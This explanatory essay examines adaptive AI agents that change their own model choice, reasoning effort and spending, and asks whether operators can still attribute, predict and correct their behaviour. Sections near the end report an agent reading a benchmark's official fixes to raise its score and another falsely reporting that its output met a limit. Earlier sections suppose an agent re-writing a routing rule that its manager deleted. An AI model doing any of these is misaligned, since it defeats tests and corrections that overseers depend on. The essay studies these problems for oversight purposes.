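# Oversight of AI agents that adapt their own resource use: cost, latency and accuracy as safety signals

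## What it means for an agent to manage its own resources

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over several steps. In a blog post on the running costs of agents, Microsoft describes one as "a loop around a model" in which the model plans, calls a tool such as a search engine or a database, reads the result and reasons again. Completing one task can take a dozen requests to the model. For each request, a person or a piece of software has to choose which model answers, how long it reasons and which tools it may use. These choices, together with the prompt and any limits, make up the agent's configuration for a run. Developers usually fix the configuration in advance, but an adaptive agent changes its own model choice, reasoning length, tools or spending while in use, often based on its own performance figures.

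Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and providers charge by the token at prices that vary widely between models. In March 2026, Amazon's cloud service charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Claude Opus 4.6, a large model from Anthropic, but $0.15 per million for either with the small model Ministral 3 8B, according to *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026).

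Many models also generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. Users mostly do not see this text, but providers bill it at the same rate as the answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model reasons. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", though some models support only part of it.

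A router decides which of several models handles a request. Some early routers were cascades, which try a cheap model first and switch to a stronger one if the answer looks poor. Others estimated a question's difficulty and chose a model accordingly. *MemPilot* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, traces the development from these early designs to routers that learn by trial and error to choose models over several steps of one task.

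### Cost, latency and accuracy

Cost is the money spent on a run, mostly on tokens. Whether it is counted per request or per finished task matters a good deal. *xRouter* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) records both, because a router that saves money on each step can still make a task expensive if the cheap steps fail and the agent has to repeat them. Token counts alone are a poor substitute for either figure. Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton noted in IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* that a cheaper model may use many more tokens if it needs several attempts.

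Latency is the time between a request and its answer. In an agent, delays add up whenever one step has to wait for another. Accuracy is the share of tasks the system gets right by an agreed test. A measurement of cost, latency or accuracy becomes a resource signal when an operator uses it as evidence about how the system is behaving.

Operators can measure cost and latency for every request within seconds, but measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answer. Developers therefore assemble an evaluation set, a collection of tasks $x_k$ with known answers $y_k$, and count how often the system's output matches. Live requests arrive without a $y_k$, so operators use substitutes, such as the score on the evaluation set, the opinion of a second model acting as judge, or the number of complaints. The problem is harder still for agents, as DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, explains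 in a blog post. Only the final output can be scored, so developers cannot tell from a wrong answer whether the planning step gave bad instructions or a later step failed to follow good ones.

Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent that handles 10,000 requests a day. Of these, 98% are routine (opening hours, delivery dates) and 2% are critical, meaning that a wrong answer does real harm (a report of account fraud, for example). The company can use either of two models.

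| | Cost per request | Right on routine requests | Right on critical requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | $0.10 | 96% | 95% |
| Small model | $0.01 | 95% | 60% |

Sending everything to the large model costs $1,000 a day, compared with $100 for the small one. The company knows both costs exactly, but it has to estimate the four percentages by checking a sample of answers by hand.

### The loop of measuring and changing

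The idea of a computer system that tunes itself is older than language models. In 2001 IBM warned that software was becoming too complex for people to install and maintain. A large database, for example, had hundreds of adjustable parameters, and few people knew how to set them. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out IBM's proposed remedy, which Paul Horn, the company's senior vice president of research, had named after the autonomic nervous system because it regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. In this design, software called an autonomic manager repeatedly monitors a database or server, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge throughout. In the paper's main example, the system upgrades itself by installing a new version and testing it. If the tests find errors, it goes back to the old version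 and looks for the cause.

The loop in a present-day agent has the same shape. Suppose the support agent starts with every request on the large model.

1. It measures. For each run it records the model, the tokens, the price and the time taken, and a score where one is available.
2. It compares. It sends 500 requests to the small model for a day and finds that they cost $5 where they would have cost $50, while the score on an evaluation set has barely moved.
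3. It changes the configuration, so that the small model now takes most of the traffic.
4. It measures again, and either keeps the change or reverses it.

*Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (Giurgiu and Nidd, 2025) describes such a loop for a group of agents that predict delivery delays at a logistics company. A coordinating agent collects telemetry, the measurements that a running system emits automatically. In the paper's example, an agent that reads customer feedback takes 220 milliseconds, with an accuracy of 0.87 and a cost of $0.01, and an agent that looks for the causes of delays takes 480 milliseconds, with an accuracy of 0.91 and a cost of $0.04. The coordinating agent uses figures like these to adjust the thresholds at which agents switch models. Over time it may learn a general policy, such as using light models for frequent, low-risk regions and accurate ones for severe anomalies.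 Giurgiu and Nidd, who work at IBM, propose this design but do not report a deployment.

Setting the goals was the one task Kephart and Chess always left to people. They expected self-management to reduce human error in day-to-day operation but magnify the consequences of any error in the goals. They thought such errors would also be hard to trace, because a goal affects the system's configuration only indirectly. They imagined a gradual handover in which software would at first only gather information, later suggest actions, and take over lower-level decisions once people trusted it.

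### Four places where adaptation happens

When people say an agent is "choosing a cheaper option", the choice may happen in different parts of the system, under the control of different parties.

At the smallest scale, a single model adjusts how much it reasons about each request. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes how a model may answer a simple factual question directly but reason at length about a difficult debugging task. In one sample response on that page, reasoning accounts for 312 of the 348 billed output tokens. Developers can influence the amount of reasoning through the effort setting, which Anthropic calls soft guidance. They can also impose a hard cap on the tokens of each request, but an agent that makes many requests gets a fresh cap each time, so the cap does not limit the cost of the whole task. LangChain's *reasoning effort*,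 a reference page for a popular agent-building library, explains that with GPT-6 models, a developer's program can also change the effort level part-way through a conversation by attaching a new one to any message.

A provider can also adapt resource use on the customer's behalf. Microsoft sells a model router that receives requests at a single address, assesses each one and passes it to one of several models. The customer picks a mode (cost, quality or a balance of the two) and may restrict the router to an approved list of models. If a model is unavailable, the router moves the request to the next best one. The agent sends every request to the same address and plays no part in choosing which model answers.

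In other systems the agent itself picks the model. Qian and colleagues, at Salesforce, trained a small language model to act as router: it can answer a question directly or call on stronger models such as GPT-5 as though they were tools. Training rewarded it according to

$$R = R_{\text{binary}} \times (K - \lambda C),$$

where $R_{\text{binary}}$ is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the total cost of the models called, $K$ is a fixed bonus for success and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on spending. A wrong answer earns nothing however cheap it was, and among right answers the cheaper one earns more. The support agent's figures show how much rests on $\lambda$. With $K = 1$ and costs in dollars, the expected reward favours the small model for routine requests and the large one for critical requests as long as $\lambda$ lies between roughly 0.12 and 3.9. Below that range the large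 model wins everywhere, and above it the small model does. People choose $\lambda$, and they choose it before the router handles its first live request.

An agent that picks models also needs to know what each can do. *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems* (Smirnova, Nasiri and colleagues, 2025) found that the written descriptions such agents rely on often misstate the models' real capabilities. Replacing the descriptions with measured performance raised accuracy by 0.90% to 11.92%, depending on the task, and cut the time needed to select a model from 4.51 seconds to 7.2 milliseconds. A router trained by trial and error can also end up repeatedly calling one strong, expensive model, a failure that *SkillOrchestra* (2026) describes as "routing collapse".

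An agent's most far-reaching adaptation is to revise its own operating rules, because the new rules govern every later run. The policy that Giurgiu and Nidd's coordinator would learn is one example. *SkillOrchestra* comes close in practice. It extracts a handbook of skills from records of earlier runs, with estimates of how well each agent performs each skill and at what cost, and consults the handbook when it assigns work. Microsoft's "agent optimizer" tests an agent on real tasks, generates new candidate instructions, tool descriptions and model choices, and ranks them by score, but a person decides which candidate to deploy.

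These mechanisms can operate at the same time without being coordinated. An agent may choose a model because it was fast last week, while the provider's router is shifting traffic based on other criteria. Kephart and Chess foresaw that when each component adapts to others that are also adapting, the system as a whole is not guaranteed to stabilize.

### The usual objective

Most of these systems pursue some version of the same goal. Write $\theta$ for a configuration, $C$ for the cost of a task, $\hat{A}$ for measured accuracy and $L$ for latency. The aim is then

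$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[C(\theta)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{A}(\theta) \ge a_{\min}, \quad L(\theta) \le \ell_{\max}.$$

The solution is the configuration with the lowest expected cost among those whose measured accuracy is at least $a_{\min}$, the accuracy floor, and whose latency is at most $\ell_{\max}$. The hat over the $A$ marks an estimate, so the constraint applies to accuracy measured on a particular set of tasks, not to true accuracy in live use.

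Hua and colleagues also give a version without an accuracy floor, in which the developer maximises accuracy minus a weighted cost and a weighted latency. The two versions can lead to different choices. In the weighted version, a large enough saving in cost or latency can offset any loss of accuracy, whereas a floor rules out every configuration below it, however much it saves.

Their results on BFCL show the limits in practice. BFCL is a benchmark of 200 tasks in which a model must call software functions correctly over several turns.

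| Model | Measured accuracy | Average latency | Cost of the 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 42.4 s | $60.13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 21.3 s | $3.85 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 60.5 s | $1.90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 20.9 s | $11.98 |

With a minimum accuracy of 70% and no time limit, the objective selects Qwen3 Next. With a 50-second limit, it selects Kimi K2.5, which costs twice as much. With a 21-second limit, no model qualifies, so the developer has to give up either speed or accuracy. Haiku costs more than two models that score higher, so price is not a reliable guide to quality.

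### The case for adaptation

Supporters of adaptation start from how companies build agents. A team picks the strongest model available to see whether an idea works, and then, according to Microsoft, the prototype's defaults quietly become the permanent design. Most of the work in a typical application is classifying, extracting and reformatting text, which smaller models do well, but the company pays the strongest model's price for all of it. Because an agent makes many requests per task, the company pays the difference many times over. Microsoft sells tools meant to fix this problem, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

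Measurements by Hua and colleagues support the basic claim, though they are not independent of Microsoft, since Hua works at Microsoft Research and the others at Columbia and Cornell. They tested nine models, singly or in pairs, on four benchmarks. They report that, at comparable accuracy, the most expensive choice cost 13 to 32 times as much as the cheapest. The factor of 32 comes from comparing Opus with Qwen3 Next in the table above. With 200 tasks, a score of 70% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the tie between those two is less exact than it looks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, one model planned and another searched and answered. The best pair scored 74.27% and cost $2.64 for 199 questions. Another pair scored 71.83% for $0.13, about a twentieth of the price.

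The best HotpotQA pair used the cheapest model, Ministral 3 8B, as its planner. Opus tended to answer from memory in that role instead of using the search tools, and with Opus in both roles accuracy fell to 31.71%. That figure should be treated with some caution, because DAPLab's earlier blog post on the project reported about 73% for the same pairing. Still, if a model's value depends on its place in the system, a ranking of models isn't enough to identify the right configuration, which is a good reason to search by experiment.

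Savings this large are not universal. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Opus was the most accurate model at 74.75%, and every cheaper model lost some accuracy. Searching all 81 pairs on HotpotQA also cost $51.90, although a more selective method came within a point of the best result for about a quarter of that. Developers ran the search before deployment, on questions with known answers, so the agents did not adapt themselves. The experiments therefore show how much could be saved, but not whether an agent could find the savings itself in live use, without known answers.

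Some people doubt the effort will stay worthwhile. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, told IT Brew that businesses keep buying the most capable models because their prices are falling so fast. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a single strong model may remain simpler and more predictable than a learned router.

The support agent could use a router to send the 200 critical requests to the large model and the 9,800 routine ones to the small model. This would cut the daily cost from $1,000 to $118 and keep accuracy on critical requests at 95%. The company would get about 98 more wrong answers a day, all on routine requests, and would save $9 for each. These figures assume that the router can identify critical requests before any model has answered them. Any it misses would go to the small model, which gets 60% of them right.

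## Whether operators can still tell what the system is doing

Suppose the support agent assures a customer that a fraudulent charge on her card is genuine. The manager who handles the complaint wants to know which model answered, whether the same message would get the same answer again, where the next fraud report will go, and how to make sure it goes to the large model. When the company sent every message to one model, most of these questions had obvious answers. Once a router splits messages between models, the manager may be able to answer only some of them.

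Legibility is the operator's ability to answer all four. Stated as tests:

1. Attribute. Given an output, the operator can name the configuration that produced it.
2. Reproduce. The operator can run the same request again under the same configuration. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the test is whether repeated runs give a similar spread of answers.
3. Predict. Given a new request, the operator can tell beforehand which configuration the system will use.
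4. Intervene. The operator can change the configuration, and the change lasts.

Some notation helps to keep the tests apart. Let $x_t$ be the request at time $t$, and let $h_t$ be the history that the system consults, such as recent scores, prices and spending. The policy $\pi_t$ is the rule that picks a configuration from them:

$$\theta_t = \pi_t(x_t, h_t).$$

To attribute an output, the operator must know $\theta_t$ after the run. To reproduce it, the operator must also still have access to everything in $\theta_t$, including the model version. Predicting requires knowing $\pi_t$ and $h_t$ before the run, and intervening requires the power to set $\theta_t$ or $\pi_t$. The policy has a subscript because some agents revise it too. An operator may be able to do some of these things but not others. For example, a company may know exactly which model produced an output in March but be unable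 to reproduce that output in July because the provider has withdrawn the model.

Three better-known terms have related meanings. Observability, a term software engineers took from control theory, is how well people can work out a system's internal state from its telemetry. It helps with attribution, but a company can have perfect records of a provider's router without being able to control it. Explainability concerns the reasons for an output, and a system can give false ones. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) estimated that an agent is wrong about why it did something 10% of the time, and sounds just as confident when it is wrong. Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model. A manager who knows nothing about those computations can still pass all four tests if the company wrote the routing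 rule itself.

### The argument that adaptation defeats oversight

The worry about adaptive agents is that people cannot oversee them. The argument is that a person must know which configuration is acting to oversee a system, and an adaptive agent changes its configuration faster than people can review the changes.

The first premise rests on the fact that operators learn about a system by testing it, and each test result applies to a particular configuration. The small model gets 60% of critical requests right and the large one 95%, so a manager who does not know which model is answering cannot tell which figure applies. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to understand the systems' limitations and detect anomalies. Both tasks are hard without knowing which configuration is running.

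Still, the premise is too strong. The two models are almost equally accurate on routine requests, so the manager can safely ignore which one told a customer the opening hours. The configuration matters when the choices differ in a way the operator cares about, which for the support agent means on critical requests.

For the second premise, what counts as fast depends on how quickly evidence comes in. By a statistical rule of thumb, if $n$ independent trials show no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The support agent receives 200 critical requests a day, and someone has to check by hand which requests those were. If the router sends all 1,400 critical requests in a week to the large model, the company can be fairly sure that it misroutes fewer than about 0.21% of them, or one every two days. If the agent instead revises its routing rules every night,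 each version handles only 200 critical requests. Even a day with no errors is then consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, or three misrouted requests a day, and by the time the company has that figure, the agent has already replaced the rules it applies to.

A router that switches between two models a thousand times an hour under one fixed rule doesn't cause this difficulty, because every request adds evidence about the same rule. The second premise is therefore about the policy $\pi$, and it holds when $\pi$ changes before the operator has gathered enough evidence about it.

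Airline pilots faced an older form of this problem when autopilots became more complex. An autopilot has many modes, and the same action by the pilot can have different effects depending on which mode is active. Nadine Sarter and David Woods described the resulting confusion in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). A pilot makes a mode error by doing something that would be right in one mode while the aircraft is in another. Newer automation made these errors harder to avoid because pilots also had to keep track of mode changes they had not just commanded. For instance, the system could change mode when the aircraft reached an altitude the crew had set earlier.

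Cockpit displays showed the active mode, so a pilot who looked could tell which mode explained the aircraft's behaviour. It was harder to notice a mode change in time or anticipate the next one. An agent may be harder to follow than an aircraft because it may arrive at a configuration that nobody has tried, whereas manufacturers define an aircraft's modes in advance and pilots train on them. But a support manager rarely has to react within seconds, as a pilot might.

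### Whether rules or records are enough

An operator doesn't need to watch each choice an agent makes if the agent follows a fixed, readable rule, such as "messages that mention fraud go to the large model". Some agents have no such rule. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. Its example of executing a policy is a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a cluster of computers in a desired state by applying corrections that a developer specified beforehand. An agent built on a language model works out a course of action during the run, from its goal, observations and memory. Its permissions, tools and available computing power still limit what it can do, so the human operator may know the range of possible choices without knowing which one comes next.

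Learned routers fall between the two. The policy exists before the run, but as a large set of numbers that nobody can usefully read, although the operator can still execute it. If the support company has a copy of the new routing rules, it can run last week's 1,400 critical requests through them and see where each would go. The replay might take minutes, and a clean result would give the same 0.21% bound before the rules reach any customer. This addresses much of the second premise, provided that the agent waits for the test and that next week's requests resemble last week's. A company that rents a provider's router usually cannot test the new version privately or delay its arrival.

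Logs restore attribution if the system stores the configuration with every output. The manager can then trace the bad fraud answer to the small model, however often the agent has changed its configuration since. The stored configuration also makes the answer easier to reproduce. But a log records past requests and choices, so it helps predict the system's behavior only if the policy stays the same and the next request resembles earlier ones.

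A forecast of this kind can fail even when the policy is fixed. Suppose the support agent's rules send everything to the small model once the day's spending passes $150. An ordinary day costs $118, so a log of a hundred ordinary days shows no sign of the threshold, and every fraud report in it went to the large model. Then a data breach brings in 1,000 critical requests on one day, spread evenly among the usual 9,800 routine ones. With the usual routing, the day would cost $198, and spending passes $150 about three-quarters of the way through. The last 242 critical requests therefore go to the small model, which gets about 97 of them wrong, compared with 12 for the large one. The manager could not have predicted the switch from the log, but anyone who had read the rules could have.

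So the original conclusion holds in a narrower form. Adaptation prevents effective oversight when the policy keeps changing, the operator cannot test new versions before they take effect, and the available configurations differ in important ways.

### The GPT-5 router

ChatGPT's router is a public test of these ideas, because OpenAI launched it, repaired it and withdrew most of it within thirteen months. ChatGPT was working as a chatbot rather than an agent, and OpenAI's staff made the larger changes. The changes affected users, who had even less access to the system than a business customer would.

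OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as "one unified system", so that people no longer had to choose from a long list of models (Fortune, 2025). Chief executive Sam Altman had called the old menu a "very confusing mess", according to *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). GPT-5 included several models, some quick and some built for reasoning, with smaller "mini" versions of both, and a router chose which one handled each request. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router considered the type and complexity of the request, the tools it needed, and explicit wishes such as "think hard". The router also learned from users' behaviour and moved people who had used up their allowance to the mini versions. OpenAI did not disclose how it built the router.

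GPT-5's routing failed on the first day. In a post of 8 August, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of commission for a chunk of the previous day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* reports that users had meanwhile been posting GPT-5's simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. Many of them thought GPT-5 was a single model, as Goldman reports, so they had little reason to suspect the routing.

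Outside specialists could not tell much more about what the system was doing. Jiaxuan You, who studies model routing at the University of Illinois, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, which would explain small contradictions within an answer, but he could not confirm it. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, pointed out that outsiders could not rule out that GPT-4 had also used routing.

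Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to request reasoning manually. He also announced changes to the router's "decision boundary", the point at which it switches models. Those changes may well have improved the answers, but they also meant that the router's policy on the second day differed from its policy on the first. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT soon gained three manual settings, Auto, Fast and Thinking, and that users could see which model had written an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button. The manual settings let users intervene, but Auto remained as hard to predict as before.

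The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that, shortly after the launch, Altman said the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan. The router may not account for all of that rise, since OpenAI was also doubling the GPT-5 allowance for Plus subscribers, but it still moved many people to a slower and more expensive configuration they hadn't chosen.

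On 11 December 2025 OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheap plan sold in some countries. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected Thinking themselves. OpenAI's stated purpose, in a release note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, was "to maximize choice". According to The Decoder's summary of WIRED's reporting, an unnamed source gave WIRED a different reason, which was that reasoning models could take minutes to answer and the router that did the switching had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder and Gizmodo add that the change saved money, which is plausible, but the cost motive is their interpretation and OpenAI did not confirm it.

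The withdrawal was a decision about speed and engagement, but it also removed a safety measure. The router had been sending messages from people who showed signs of mental distress to reasoning models, which OpenAI considered better at handling them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI defended the change by saying GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks. That may be true, though neither The Decoder nor Gizmodo cites an independent check. Users who read OpenAI's announcement, as Gizmodo quotes it, would have learned about reasoning and choice but nothing about distress.

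Paying subscribers kept the router for another nine months while OpenAI rearranged its controls. In March 2026 the company reduced the menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro and moved the switch for automatic routing into a settings panel. TechRadar's *ChatGPT n’utilise pas une seule IA* pointed out that two people with identical screens might now be using different models. By June, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, people who selected Thinking themselves always saw a trace of the model's reasoning. If Instant switched to Thinking on its own and the reasoning was brief, the trace might not appear, so the user might get no sign that the model had changed.

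On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers as well, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. ChatGPT can still switch automatically "for safety purposes", though OpenAI does not say in the notes what triggers such a switch. Otherwise, people on these plans now choose how much reasoning they want. This makes it easier for them to tell how much reasoning the system is using, but nothing in the reported history suggests that OpenAI made the change for that reason.

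### Four cases compared

The table applies the four tests to systems that an operator might have to oversee.

| | Attribute | Reproduce | Predict | Intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published switching rule | Yes | Yes, if both models stay available | Yes | Yes, if the operator owns the rule |
| Learned router | Yes, with a record of the model | Yes, with a frozen copy of the router | Only as a rate | Bluntly |
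| Agent that rewrites its routing rules | Only with a saved copy of each version | Only with the old rules and history | Until the next revision | Yes, but the agent may undo it |
| Fixed model name, changed default | Wrongly | Often not | Until the change | Only for settings still on offer |

If the support company writes its own switching rule and keeps both models available, it passes every test. A provider's published rule can fail some of them. According to OpenAI, in June 2026 Plus and Go subscribers to ChatGPT could send 160 messages every three hours, after which their chats moved to a mini model until the limit reset. Anyone who kept count could attribute and predict the switch. But OpenAI leaves these fallback models out of the menu, so a subscriber who wanted to reproduce an answer from one would have had to use up the allowance again. Free users could not reliably predict the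 switch even if they knew about it, because their limit could vary with the market, the state of the system and their own usage.

How well an operator can understand a learned router depends largely on who runs it. A company that trained its own, as Qian and colleagues did, can store each choice, freeze a version and replay old requests through it. The replay might show that 98% of fraud reports go to the large model, but the manager still couldn't tell whether the next one will. Individual mistakes are also hard to correct. The company can bypass the router or take a model off its list, but retraining the router to fix one kind of request may change how it handles others. If the router keeps learning from users, as GPT-5's did, an old replay gradually becomes a less useful guide to its current behavior.

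When an agent rewrites its own routing rules, its choices are harder to explain, because each new policy depends on the previous one and on recent results. Suppose the support agent sees that the small model has scored well on refunds, and writes a rule sending refund disputes to it. A month later a customer reports a fraudulent charge by asking for a refund, and the small model answers. The log shows which model answered, but to find out why the agent used it, the manager needs the rules in force that day and the scores that led to them. If the manager then deletes the rule, the agent may write it again from the same scores, so a lasting correction has to lock the rule or change the goal behind it. This agent is easier to oversee than a learned router in one respect: if it writes its rules in ordinary language, people can read them, although they have to read them again after each revision.

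The last row of the table covers a system that seems fixed to the operator, who picks a model by name, but changes when the provider updates that model. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, both in ChatGPT and for developers, and announced another update on 24 June. The name stayed the same, so identical log entries a month apart could refer to models that behave differently. Default settings can change too. The company's help page on GPT-5.5 lists "Standard" as the new default for thinking time and "Extended", which allows more reasoning, as the previous default for Plus subscribers. Subscribers who had never changed the setting therefore got less reasoning from an option with the same name.

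When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on 12 June, existing conversations continued on the corresponding GPT-5.5 model. OpenAI warns on its help page that answers in older chats may differ as a result. Agents can change in the same way. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, offers preset levels of power. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that some subscribers might find these presets using GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Anthropic also made changes of this kind to its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2026.

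OpenAI published all these changes, so an operator who follows the notes can at least date them. Setting a thinking time explicitly also offers some protection, because ChatGPT saves that setting. But an operator who relies on the name alone is worse off than one who knowingly runs a learned router, because the records look complete but are wrong, and nothing prompts anyone to check them. Whether operators can tell what a system is doing depends less on how often it adapts than on whether they can decide when a change takes effect and can still use the old version afterwards.

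### How developers oversee agents in practice

All of this assumes that operators would use the four abilities if they had them. In roughly hour-long interviews in July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues asked 17 developers how they oversee the software agents that write code for them. All were experienced programmers or regular users of agents, and 12 used one every day. They oversaw agents by setting limits before the work began, planning it jointly with the agent, watching the run, and reviewing the result, though they rarely watched. Most never took the initiative to look at the agent's reasoning, and those who did mostly skimmed it.

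Several people overseeing agents knew little about how those agents were configured. One worked with an agent that another team had set up, and did not think their own team chose the model. Another was "not even sure what reasoning [agents] are using". A third had left the default settings unchanged. Intervening was also difficult. One developer tried to redirect an agent mid-run, but it did not get back on track, and the developer found that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

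These developers still believed they were overseeing their agents, which counts against the premise that oversight requires knowing the configuration. They oversaw the agents by judging the product, either planning in detail and then assuming the agent had followed the plan, or taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as imperfect but unavoidable, given how much agents produce. The approach suits code, which a person can read and test before anyone depends on it, but it would work much less well for the support agent, whose answers go straight to customers.

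Money and computing costs mattered little in the developers' decisions about oversight, probably in large part because most worked for well-funded technology firms with generous token limits. Twelve of the 17 developers and all three researchers worked at Microsoft. Someone who never sees the bill has no reason to ask why one run cost three times as much as another. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which finished quickly, so watching them run seemed unnecessary. Teams with tight budgets, or with agents that run for many hours, may behave differently.

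Three of the developers mentioned unusually long runs or conversations as a hint that an agent was no longer doing its task properly. One had noticed that after half an hour to an hour, when a lot of text had accumulated, an agent "starts doing random things".

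## What a change in cost, latency or accuracy does and does not show

The developers who took a long run as a hint of trouble were treating latency as a symptom of a fault. A measurement can also be an objective the system tries to improve, or evidence that someone is using the system for unapproved work. The measurement has to meet different requirements for each of these uses.

The support agent's daily bill of $118 can be treated as an objective or as a symptom. If it is an objective, the company compares the average cost of one configuration with that of another, and it hardly matters why any single request was expensive. A manager who treats the bill as a symptom compares it with a baseline, the record of normal behaviour that a monitor uses to assess new runs. A bill of $160 might mean that the agent keeps retrying a database that has stopped responding, but the manager can't tell whether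 $160 is unusual without knowing how much the bill varies when nothing is wrong.

The manager has to match spending against approved work before using the bill as evidence of unauthorised activity. If the agent's records add up to $118 and the provider charges $131, $13 is unaccounted for, perhaps because of a pricing error or a thief using the company's access key. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026), a study of what reasoning costs, makes the same check by comparing calculated totals with the change in the account balance. A match doesn't rule out misuse, because an agent can do unapproved work during a recorded run.

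These uses can interfere with each other. Once an agent picks configurations to lower the bill, a low bill may only mean that it has skipped work the manager wanted.

### Causes of a rise or a fall

Each signal can move in either direction for harmless or harmful reasons.

| Change | Harmless causes | Harmful causes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rises | Harder requests; higher prices; a planned retry on a stronger model | Endless retries; unapproved work; a stolen access key |
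| Cost falls | Easier requests; lower prices; a cheaper model that does the job equally well | Skipped checks; abandoned tasks; critical requests sent to a weak model |
| Latency rises | A busy provider; harder requests; longer reasoning | A loop; a failing tool; unapproved work on the same machines |
| Latency falls | Faster hardware; reuse of text already processed | Skipped checks; an unannounced switch to a weaker model |
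| Accuracy rises | A better model; easier test questions | An agent that has found the answers; a judge that passes bad work |
| Accuracy falls | A harder or corrected test; chance | A worse model or prompt; corrupted data; faulty routing |

A fall in cost can be as alarming as a rise. Suppose the support agent's router starts sending all 200 critical requests to the small model. The daily bill falls from $118 to $100, and the number of wrong answers to critical requests rises from 10 to 80. The bill would also be $100 on a day when the router worked perfectly and only 20 customers had critical requests. The manager has to check which requests went to which model to tell these two days apart.

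An agent can also save money by skipping checks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts of agent runs on three benchmarks for specific behaviours. Agents that explicitly checked their results, such as by writing tests or comparing sources, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and agents may reach the checking stage mainly when a task is already going well.

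Some checks add nothing. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that agents checked their work more at higher reasoning effort, both on tasks they passed at low and high effort and on tasks they failed at both. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at its highest effort that its output met a numerical limit, but the external test found that it did not, although the low-effort run had passed. The company's bill might fall by about the same amount whether the support agent stops rereading its replies, which may do no harm, or stops looking up a customer's transactions before answering a fraud report, which is a serious problem.

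A rise in accuracy can also signal a problem. Sun and colleagues tested agents on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from real software projects whose history, in the original version, could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort, so part of its apparent improvement came from finding the answer. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the drop may come from the internet restrictions, which could also block legitimate searches, but all eight models scored lower at their highest effort after these changes. An operator who saw only the two scores might conclude that the model had got worse, when the test had become harder to pass by looking up the fix.

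This shortcut didn't save money either. On the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level in the original version, its average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high. An operator who checked only unusually cheap runs for shortcuts would have missed this one.

### How much normal runs vary

Agents' costs vary widely even when nothing is wrong. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. In the one run that the researchers traced step by step, costs jumped when the agent read new files, ran tests or wrote its final summary, all ordinary parts of the job.

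Some of this variation remains even when researchers remove as much randomness as they can. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task, switching off the random choice of words where possible. Token and computing use still varied considerably between runs, especially on general assistant tasks that involved browsing the web. For most models, the variation was larger on complex tasks, which makes a baseline less reliable for the tasks where an operator might most want one.

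Even a change in average cost may have no obvious cause. Moon sent 30 competition mathematics problems to Claude Sonnet 5, five times with the effort setting explicitly on "high" and five times with no setting, which according to Anthropic's documentation also means high. The median cost was about four cents per call either way, and the most expensive calls cost between 53 and 59 cents. The explicit setting cost about 15% more on average, which chance alone would not easily explain, while accuracy did not detectably change. An operator who saw the higher cost would have found no explanation in the documentation.

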